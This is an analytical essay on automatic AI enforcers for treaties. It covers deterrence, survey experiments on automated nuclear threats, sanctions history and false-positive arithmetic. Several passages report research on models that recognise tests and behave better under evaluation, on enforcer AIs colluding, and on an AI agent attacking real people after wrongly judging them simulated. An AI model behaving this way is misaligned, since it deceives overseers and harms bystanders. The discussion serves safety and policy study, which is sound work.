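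CliqueBot is fragile because a stray comment in one copy would end the cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

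Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

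Few people would have guessed this from reading the code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) presents other pairs of programs that surprisingly cooperate or defect, even though each can read all of the other's code. Two states could therefore publish everything about their enforcers and still fail to foresee how the enforcers would interact.

Rivals will probably have only partial knowledge of an enforcer. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program only a belief about the other's code, and in their experiments more transparency sustained more cooperation. They see this as both an opportunity and a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other might collude. A treaty that relied on several AI enforcers to watch one another would run that risk.

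Anyone can find the line of code that states CliqueBot's rule, but an enforcer built on a neural network would have no such line. Training produces a network by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and no single weight contains the rule. Inspectors with all the weights could follow every calculation and still not know what the network would do in an untested situation. To prove that it always enforced the treaty, they would also need a mathematical definition of a violation that covered every way of disguising one.

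Leskelä observes that no human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next action. Researchers mostly do not understand even the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. A reader of her survey objected that researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but not the strengths of its connections, whereas someone with an artificial neural network's weights has everything needed to run it. The objection seems fair, since inspectors who cannot interpret an enforcer's weights could still run it through thousands of invented violations and see what it does.

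### What tests can show

Suppose the enforcer responds correctly to 300 staged violations in a row. If real violations are just like the staged ones, inspectors can be about 95% confident that the enforcer would fail to respond correctly to less than 1% of them.

But a rival may suspect that the enforcer follows the rule in tests and would stand down if its owner really cheated. Suppose the rival puts the chance of this at 50%, and that such an enforcer would stand down in a test only when it mistook the test for real cheating. If it makes this mistake in one test out of ten, 30 clean tests raise the rival's confidence that the enforcer would act from 50% to 96%. If it makes the mistake in one test out of a hundred, they raise it only to 57%. If it never makes the mistake, clean tests don't raise the rival's confidence at all.

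Current models recognise tests often but not always. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

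*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did better in the real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. If an enforcer's rule is public, the purpose of every drill will be obvious, so drills may mostly show how the enforcer behaves when it knows what the examiners want.

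Some newer models seem to react to being tested. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illicit shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Another blog post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for the related Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped one of the model's choices. cheema objects that the company gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that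 one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Access to an enforcer's internals may help rivals predict whether it will act. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations, which made it behave in tests as it did with real users. Inspectors could try this on an enforcer if its owner allowed that much access.

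Another approach is to test models on real cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer one write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts covering the same categories. Its frequency forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was off by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2.

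That is useful for a chatbot, but an enforcer would need much better forecasts. If inspectors expected an enforcer to fail in 10% of violations and their forecast was off by a factor of five, it might fail in half of them. The method also needs a large supply of past cases. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but an enforcer that deterred well would leave almost no real violations to replay.

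After years of drills, a real violation would look much like another drill. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that a test can still be a fair guide to a model's behaviour, even if the model suspects a test, as long as the same task would make it suspicious in real use. The resemblance therefore makes drills more informative, but it also means that the enforcer might not realise when the consequences were real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the episode and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people,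 which suggests that asking an enforcer what it would do is a poor way to find out.

### After the inspectors leave

Even a perfect inspection would show only what the enforcer was like on the day it was inspected. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help make such threats. Adversaries would have to verify that the systems they know about have this limitation, and that there are no highly capable systems they don't know about. Both are difficult, especially if the United States wants to keep its AI methods secret.

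The enforcer's owner might have a secret AI system able to disable it, and ruling this out could require tracking large numbers of the owner's chips. The owner could also tamper with the enforcer. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so rivals need evidence that nobody has altered the model since they inspected it. They could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, but they would still have to verify that the fingerprinted model was the one in control.

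The owner's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A government that sincerely intends to keep its word may lose office, or become more aggressive once it sees a chance to dominate. A rival therefore needs to believe that the owner can't disable the enforcer, not just that it doesn't want to. Even automatic degradation, a proposed device that would destroy or lock a state's own assets if it struck first, would have to pass the same inspections.

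Replacing the enforcer with a new version gives rivals more reason to doubt that it will act. If a rival is 95% confident that each new version will keep to the rule, its confidence falls to about 60% after ten replacements and about 40% after eighteen. Keeping the first version forever would avoid this, but developers would get better at hiding violations from an enforcer that never improved.

Patell and Guest consider a safeguard under which each AI system would help build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely difficult. It could also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and the same technique could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

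Rivals also have to worry about the other AI agents that work for the enforcer's owner. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues that AI agents willing to break the law would make it harder to reach agreements now about what happens after AGI. He imagines two companies considering a deal to share future profits so that neither has to rush and neglect safety. The first company fears that the second will build an AGI to enrich its shareholders. That AGI might secretly earn money and send it straight to them, bypassing the company's accounts. It might also corrupt the courts that heard any complaint. The first company therefore refuses the deal, even if the second's managers are honest.

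A treaty on AGI has the same weakness. A government might honestly order compliance while an AI agent told to keep the country ahead rents chips abroad under false names or interferes with the enforcer's sensors. O'Keefe proposes that the parties use only AI agents that follow the law, and that a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, confirm this. He thinks such an agreement would give much more assurance, though not complete assurance. The inspector would have to predict how the agents would behave, and rivals have the same difficulty with the enforcer itself.

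### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Much of the evidence that would convince a rival that the enforcer will act would also help a violator evade it. Developers can already stay just under a published limit. If the owner also publishes the enforcer's weights, a developer can run a private copy, test thousands of disguised versions of a project on it, and choose one that it does not act against. Secrecy prevents this testing, but developers may then doubt that the enforcer would act, or even that it exists.

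Suppose that enforcement always succeeds once it begins, and that a violator gains 10 if it gets away with cheating and loses 20 if it doesn't. It is deterred when *d* × *r*, the chance of detection times the chance it assigns to a response, is above 0.33. Under secrecy, monitors catch 80% of violations, but the violator expects a response to only 40% of those, so *d* × *r* is 0.32 and it cheats. After publication, it expects a response to 90% of detected violations, but it has also learned to hide better. If detection falls to 50%, *d* × *r* rises to 0.45 and the violator is deterred. If detection falls to 35%, *d* × *r* is again about 0.32 and the violator still cheats.

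AI companies face a similar choice about their own safety tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that companies remove details of tests and oversight mechanisms from the data they use to train potentially dangerous models. The paper admits that the case still rests heavily on intuition. The suggestion is also relevant to an enforcer with a published design, because developers trying to evade the enforcer could ask their own AI systems, which might have been trained on the design, to find its weaknesses.

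Owners could compromise by publishing the rule and the response, keeping some sensors secret, and letting foreign inspectors study the weights on site without taking a copy. There is a small precedent for such access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly describe the limits on their work. But Apollo isn't a hostile government, and an inspector from a state that was planning to cheat would be there partly to learn how to do it.

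Disclosing how the enforcer works weakens it least when it is a simple counter in a declared chip, because a developer who understands the counter still has to get past it. Disclosure does the most damage in the search for hidden projects, where a state that learned which satellite images and tip-offs would trigger the enforcer would know what to conceal.

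## Evidence from survey experiments and automatic sanctions

No state has faced an AI enforcer, so there is no record of how violators respond to one. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments and automatic sanctions. The experiments test whether people are more likely to believe a threat and give in to it when a computer would carry it out. The sanctions, which laws and agreements impose without a new political decision, show whether governments keep an automatic penalty in place once it starts to hurt them.

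### A nuclear threat carried out by a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran experiments because no historical case provides a clean test. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, as they describe it, left the final decision to launch to a person. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a bunker.

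The respondents read about a hypothetical crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

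In the first study, some respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that the automated system was on.

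Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance. They expected automation to make the threat more believable and people more willing to back down. They also expected drawbacks for Russia, because people would see the country as more threatening, support more military spending, become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, and worry more about an accidental launch.

The first study surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023. On average, those who read about the computer rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin. They were also less willing to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% in the other group. Still, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia.

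The second study surveyed about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the sentence giving the computer the final decision had exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might well have an override, so they removed it and the matching sentence about Putin. Automation again made the threat more believable. It also appeared to make people more willing to back down, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

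The third study tested the softer wording on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give the MPs' average answers in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper. The MPs thought a nuclear strike was about equally likely whether Putin decided (38.5%) or the computer did (39.1%), but their support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated.

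| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Wording | A computer has the final decision | Final decision not mentioned | Same as Study 2 |
| Did automation make a nuclear strike seem likelier? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear effect |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
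| Did it make an accident seem likelier? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

The MPs' answers do not fit well with the theory that automation deters by raising *r*, because some MPs backed down even though *r* hardly changed among them.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it, and some may have preferred to avoid even a small chance of a catastrophe. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from something so unprecedented. Both are plausible, but a treaty could not rely on either for long, because the uncertainty and novelty would fade as governments got used to the enforcer. The nine-point gap is also only about ten MPs, and a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in fifty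 if automation made no difference.

Belief in the threat explains only part of the public's reaction. Schwartz and Horowitz report that, in the first study, the higher perceived chance of a strike accounted for somewhat more than a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Much of the rest may have come from fear of an accident.

In their earlier version, respondents read a vaguer threat before either nuclear one. In it, Putin warned NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicit raised MPs' opposition to crossing the red line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. Most of the increase therefore came from stating the response explicitly, which a council of governments enforcing a treaty could do while keeping the decision to respond for itself. This is some evidence against Hendrycks and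 Khoja's view that vague red lines deter well enough.

### The costs that did and did not appear

Of the four drawbacks that Schwartz and Horowitz predicted, only the fear of accidents appeared, and only among the public. People who read about the computer did not see Russia as significantly more threatening, and their views on military spending and disarmament did not differ significantly. The MPs' survey was too short to include these questions. Schwartz and Horowitz think the computer could add little because any explicit nuclear threat was enough to make almost everyone alarmed about Russia and unwilling to disarm.

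Compared with the vague warning, however, both explicit threats made the public see Russia as more threatening and made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to disarm. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders often hesitate to make explicit threats, so the vague warning may be the more realistic alternative. A state that automated a threat it had previously only hinted at could therefore provoke the reaction Schwartz and Horowitz predicted. The state would gain credibility immediately, but its rivals would take years to acquire the extra weapons.

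A state that uses nuclear threats to coerce its rivals may benefit if they fear a mistaken launch, because they can reduce the danger by giving in. Under an AI treaty, fear of accidents gives a state that already complies less reason to do so, because it has nothing left to concede.

Let *f* be the chance that a complying state suffers a mistaken response, and suppose that this costs it the same *L* as a response to a real violation. Complying is then worth −*f* × *L* instead of zero, and the condition for deterrence becomes

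*d* × *r* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

With a prize of 10, a loss of 20 and 80% detection, raising *f* from zero to 13% raises the *r* needed for deterrence from 0.42 to about 0.53. In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of *r* by 12.3 points and its estimate of *f* by 13. If it had the same effect on a potential violator, the added fear of mistakes would cancel nearly all of the added credibility. The survey estimates come from a very different situation, and the MPs showed neither effect. But the calculation suggests that an enforcer's reputation for accuracy may matter about as much as its reputation for resolve.

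### What carries over to AI limits

The surveys support the modest claim that some people find a threat more believable when a machine will carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes they found "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for a general audience. In the running example, where deterrence needs an *r* of 0.42, a gain of 12.3 points helps only if the violator's estimate was already above about 0.3.

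That is far less than the argument for an AI enforcer assumes. A machine that always responds should raise *r* to nearly one, yet MPs who read that intelligence agencies had confirmed an automatic launch system still put the chance of a strike at only 39%. They may have assumed that Putin could switch it off, that it would malfunction, or that nobody would let a computer start a nuclear war. People would probably find it easier to believe that a machine would disable some chips than that it would launch a nuclear strike, but they would also find it easier to believe this of a council of governments.

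The Russian threat was also one of punishment. NATO might still save Estonia after crossing the red line, whatever happened to Britain, which may be why so many respondents were willing to cross it. An enforcer that disables a project removes what a government would gain by defying it, so the support for defending Estonia is weak evidence of how many governments would do so. Respondents also had a treaty obligation to an ally under attack, whereas a government that secretly trained a forbidden model would be breaking a treaty.

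Schwartz and Horowitz studied a sudden crisis and leave open whether automation would have the same effect in a stand-off lasting years. An AI treaty would have to work mainly in such a stand-off. A government considering a secret project would have months to look for ways around the enforcer, which respondents answering a questionnaire did not have.

Finally, the respondents did not have to work out whether the system existed. A real rival would have to, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this would be very difficult. They argue that a reasonable chance that the system is real might still be enough to make a rival consider backing down, but their experiments never varied how sure respondents were that the system was on. The argument may hold for nuclear war, where a small chance of disaster weighs heavily, but a small chance of a response as mild as losing some chips would deter hardly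 anyone.

### A law that required sanctions

Surveys record only what people say they would do, but since 1977 the United States has had a law that penalises countries for testing nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) explains that this law, the Glenn Amendment, bars American aid to any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that sets off a nuclear device. The term covers every country that had not exploded one before 1967.

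Congress rewrote the law in 1994. The current text, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices*, leaves the president little choice. Once he determines that such a country has tested a device, he must impose sanctions "forthwith". The United States must end most aid, all arms sales and military financing, and most government credit. It must also oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank, stop American banks from lending to that government, and restrict exports of certain technology.

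The president may delay the sanctions once, for up to 30 days of congressional session, and can waive them only if Congress passes a resolution allowing it. He cannot delegate the decision on whether a test took place. The law has no provision for ending the sanctions, so lifting them seems to require a new law. This is automatic enforcement that can be overridden only if the president and both houses of Congress agree.

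The law still depends on the president to announce that a test has happened, and it sets no deadline, so a president could in theory delay. Delay would be hard after a nuclear explosion that the testing government had announced, but much easier if the evidence were unusual power readings at a data centre.

### India and Pakistan, 1998

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, surprising American intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association, members of Congress with quite different views of India called for the sanctions to start immediately. President Bill Clinton imposed them on 13 May, without using the 30-day delay. It was the first time a president had used the law.

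Clinton then sent a delegation to persuade Pakistan not to respond with tests of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998) reports speculation that the Americans might have offered to settle a dispute over F-16 fighter planes, which the United States had withheld since cutting off aid in 1990. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on Pakistan.

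Pakistan's decision to test is a particularly good test of the argument for automation. Its leaders had just seen the United States punish India within two days of its first test, and they had no realistic hope of testing unnoticed. Detection and response were close to certain, yet the threat of sanctions did not deter them. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said India's tests had made Pakistan's inevitable, and holding back would have badly damaged him politically.

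India's government had similar motives. It was a weak coalition, in power for less than two months, whose leading party had long wanted to test nuclear weapons, and polls showed that most Indians supported testing. The law already required sanctions in late 1995, when an earlier government reportedly backed away from a test after strong diplomatic pressure from the United States. The Congressional Research Service sees the change of government as the likely reason for the different outcome. On that account, the new government had more to gain from testing, while the threatened sanctions had not changed.

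Whatever the sanctions cost India and Pakistan, they could not take away the results of the two countries' tests or the prestige that came with them. Similarly, a firm can keep a profitable model after paying a fine.

Automation didn't make the American response noticeably faster than other countries' responses. Japan announced on 14 May that it was suspending aid loans to India reportedly worth nearly $1 billion. Germany, Australia and several other countries also imposed sanctions. When a violation is flagrant and the penalty doesn't risk a war, governments may be willing to act without a rule forcing them to.

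### How the sanctions came apart

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001) shows that American leaders quickly weakened penalties the law had forced them to impose. The law left several terms undefined, and nobody had written regulations for applying it, so the government did not announce a full plan until 18 June, five weeks after India's first test.

American farmers were among the first to benefit from an exception. The ban on government credit threatened to shut them out of a Pakistani tender for 365,000 tonnes of wheat. On 14 July, the day before the tender closed, a new law exempted the farm credit programmes. That month, officials also said that the United States would abstain on an International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan. The law required it to oppose such loans, but the government maintained that abstaining was enough.

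In October, Congress allowed the president to waive many of the sanctions for a year. Clinton announced in November that he would do so, citing Indian and Pakistani commitments on further tests. In October 1999, Congress made the waiver power permanent and extended it to all the sanctions. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on both countries.

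A separate law had automatically ended aid to Pakistan after its military coup in October 1999. By early October 2001, a Senate committee had approved a bill to set that law aside for Pakistan too. The United States needed Pakistan's help more than it wanted to punish the country for the coup or its nuclear weapons.

Clinton used the waivers to reward restraint, and those issued under the 1999 law would lapse if the country tested again, which preserved some of the threat. India and Pakistan would have had less reason to promise anything if nobody could waive the sanctions. But waivers also reduce the penalty that the next violator expects. Suppose a state values a test at 30 and loses 5 for each year of sanctions. Ten years of sanctions would deter the test because the state would lose 50, but 40 months, roughly as long as India's sanctions lasted, would not deter it because the state would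 lose only about 17.

Pakistan had reason to expect leniency from the start. The Arms Control Association notes that American aid to Pakistan required presidential waivers between 1982 and 1990, and it kept arriving. So even a government certain of being punished may doubt that the punishment will last. Sanctions are especially weak in this way because they have to continue in order to hurt. An AI enforcer that destroys a cluster of chips does its damage at once, and later leniency can only allow the violator to start again.

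### The states that never started

India and Pakistan may make sanctions look less effective than they are, because countries that give in to the threat of sanctions never have them imposed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller makes this argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He examined countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, listed the occasions when the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studied the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

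Miller found that American sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way. But after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, states that depended on the United States for trade or protection became unlikely to start one. The states that started one anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions failed against them.

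In a hypothetical group of ten states that want a nuclear weapon, eight rely heavily on American trade, and the threat of sanctions deters them. The other two build the weapon and accept the sanctions. Someone who counted only imposed sanctions would conclude that they failed every time, even though the threat prevented eight of the ten programmes.

This is the best evidence that a threat written into law can deter, and it concerns a decision much like the one a potential AGI developer would face. It does not prove that automation was responsible. Controls on nuclear exports also tightened during the same period, and states that relied on American protection had less need for their own nuclear weapons. The laws also differed in how much discretion they left the president. Miller credits a believable threat, which a government that had consistently punished violators could perhaps have made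 without any law.

His finding also suggests that a similar threat would fail against states that depend less on the enforcer. The United States could deter South Korea and Taiwan because they depended on it. The states best placed to build AGI include China and the United States itself, and neither depends as heavily on any other country. Automatic sanctions might keep a dozen smaller countries from starting an AGI project but do little to restrain China or the United States. The enforcer would probably have to stop their projects directly.

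### Snapback

Under the nuclear agreement that Iran reached with six world powers in 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, so the agreement included a way to get around vetoes.

Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any state taking part in the nuclear agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so it could use its veto to bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Diplomats called this "snapback".

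Only the second half of this procedure was automatic, because a government still had to give the notice. Inspectors found that Iran kept to the main limits until 2019. By then the United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions, which removed much of Iran's reason to comply. Iran began to exceed the limits that July, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. Britain, France and Germany could have restored the UN sanctions at any point, but they waited six years because they hoped to revive the agreement and Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned. The threat Iran faced was therefore mostly political, and Iran behaved accordingly.

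The United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the UN Security Council's 15 members objected, most of them arguing that the United States was no longer a participant. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other country continued to treat them as lifted. Snapback was designed to be automatic, but the rule could not resolve the dispute over whether anyone had validly triggered it.

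The three European governments finally gave notice on 28 August 2025, before their power to do so expired in October. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors agreed on how to resume inspections, so the countdown seems to have had some effect, but the Europeans did not think the agreement was enough. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay did no better. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

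The procedure worked as its designers intended, since no veto could stop it and the deadline pushed the Europeans into a decision they had put off for years. But Iran, Russia and China declared the restored sanctions invalid, and Iran's foreign minister soon said that the new agreement on inspections no longer applied. The Council's procedure can automatically restore the legal duty to impose sanctions, but each government still decides whether to inspect a ship or freeze a bank account. An AI enforcer that could disable chips itself would not need governments' cooperation to do so, but it would need their help to keep new chips from reaching the violator.

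### Cuts that Congress aimed at itself

The American budget cuts of 2013 tested whether politicians can use an automatic penalty to discipline themselves. In 2011, Republicans and Democrats could not agree on how to reduce the federal deficit, so the Budget Control Act gave a committee of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, until late November to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts known as the "sequester" would begin in January 2013. About half would fall on defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and most of the rest on domestic programmes that Democrats valued.

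Both parties expected the cuts to be so unpleasant that the committee would have to reach a deal, but it gave up in November 2011. President Barack Obama threatened to veto any attempt to cancel the cuts without an alternative, but said in an October 2012 debate that they would not happen. Congress postponed them by two months, and on 1 March 2013 Obama ordered cuts of about $85 billion for the rest of the financial year.

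The penalty failed to deter because its designers had misjudged how each side would compare it with the alternative. Many Republicans preferred cuts in defence spending to higher taxes, and many Democrats preferred the sequester to deep cuts in benefits such as Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Each party could also hope that the other would give in first. Raising *r* could not correct this mistake. The designers of an AI treaty could make a similar mistake if they assumed a rival would hate losing its chips as much as they would.

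The commitment did at least take effect, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause. Congress could have cancelled the cuts with an ordinary law, but only if the two parties agreed on what should replace them. They could not agree, which was also why the penalty had been needed.

The protection was weaker where the cuts hurt both parties. In April 2013, the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week, Congress voted to let the aviation authority move money from elsewhere to end the leave. Some 57,000 children lost places in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, but Congress left those cuts in place until a broader budget deal that December. Like the wheat farmers in 1998, air travellers had enough influence to win an exemption quickly. An AI enforcer that shut down a large data centre might also cut off banks, hospitals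 and businesses in the countries that had installed it, and they would soon complain to their governments.

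## What is lost when enforcement cannot be called off

Congress spared wheat farmers from the sanctions of 1998 and air travellers from the budget cuts of 2013 by changing its own rules. Nobody could grant such an exemption from an irrevocable AI enforcer. This makes the threat convincing, because a potential violator would have nobody to bribe, frighten or outlast, but it also means that an innocent owner would have nobody to appeal to if the enforcer made a mistake.

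It is hard to get the first effect without the second. Suppose the enforcer starts to disable a data centre that really is modelling the weather. The owner calls the council of governments, shows it the weather model and asks it to stop the response. If the council can do so, a developer in the middle of a forbidden training run can make the same call with a fake weather model, or threaten a war. The council may usually tell the two apart, but the response again depends on its judgement and nerve, so *r* falls below one. Kahn objected that nobody could control the Doomsday Machine, but this was also what made it persuasive.

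An enforcer that cannot be called off is most dangerous when the damage it does is also irreversible. If it only switches off chips, governments can compensate an innocent owner and buy replacements, although the enforcer may switch those off too. A council can call off later enforcement, but it still cannot undo a missile strike that it comes to regret.

### False positives

An accurate enforcer would still make many mistakes, because nearly all the sites it watched would be innocent. In a hypothetical example, it monitors 10,000 sites, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of triggering it by mistake, which averages one wrongful action a year. Real violations happen once every 20 years, and the enforcer detects 90% of them. Over 20 years, it takes on average 20 wrongful actions and 0.9 justified ones, so only about 4% of its actions are justified.

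Better deterrence lowers this percentage. If fear of the enforcer reduced violations to one every 100 years, fewer than 1% of its actions would be justified. A low percentage therefore doesn't prove that the enforcer is useless, but governments would see a long series of mistakes and hardly any successes, and would probably switch it off if they could.

For half of the enforcer's actions to be justified in the original example, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 220,000. Engineers would struggle to confirm such a low rate before giving it the power to act. They could let it watch all 10,000 sites without that power and count its false alarms. Three years without one would give them 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, but the same confidence for 1 in 220,000 would take about 67 years.

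A chip that counts its own operations might be reliable enough to trigger enforcement that cannot be called off, but broader methods of spotting dangerous progress are not. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests of AI ability into a single score and checked whether it would reveal a sudden acceleration in progress. In realistic simulations, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, which is sensible for a noisy signal but impossible if the response is irrevocable.

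When enforcement cannot be called off, the same mistake can also happen repeatedly. Suppose half of the 20 wrongful actions come from one fault, such as misreading the power use of a new cooling system. Engineers who could correct the fault after the first wrongful action would prevent the other nine. If they couldn't, the fault might cause many more than ten, because it would occur more often as more data centres installed the new system.

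### Comparing the mistakes with the violations prevented

Whether these mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm they cause. In a second invented example, automation cuts the yearly chance of a successful violation from 5% to 1% but raises the yearly chance of a wrongful action from 0.2% to 2%. A successful violation causes 100 units of harm and a wrongful action causes 50.

| | Political enforcement | Automatic enforcement | Automatic enforcement with more errors |
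| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of a successful violation | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a wrongful action | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Average yearly harm from violations | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average yearly harm from wrongful actions | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 5.1 | 2 | 6 |

Automation prevents 4 units of harm from violations each year and adds 0.9 units from wrongful actions, so it is well worth having. If the chance of a wrongful action is 10%, automation adds 4.9 units and does more harm than it prevents. The harm added equals the harm prevented when that chance is 8.2%.

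The enforcer with 10,000 sites would fail this test. One wrongful action a year, at 50 units each, would add almost 50 units of harm to prevent 4. It would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 500,000 to bring the yearly chance of a wrongful action down to 2%. Alternatively, its designers could make each mistake less harmful. At one mistake a year, automation is worthwhile if the average mistake does less than about 4 units of harm, a twenty-fifth of the harm from a successful violation. Pausing a company's computers for a fortnight might stay below that limit, but bombing them would not.

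### Iraq in 2003

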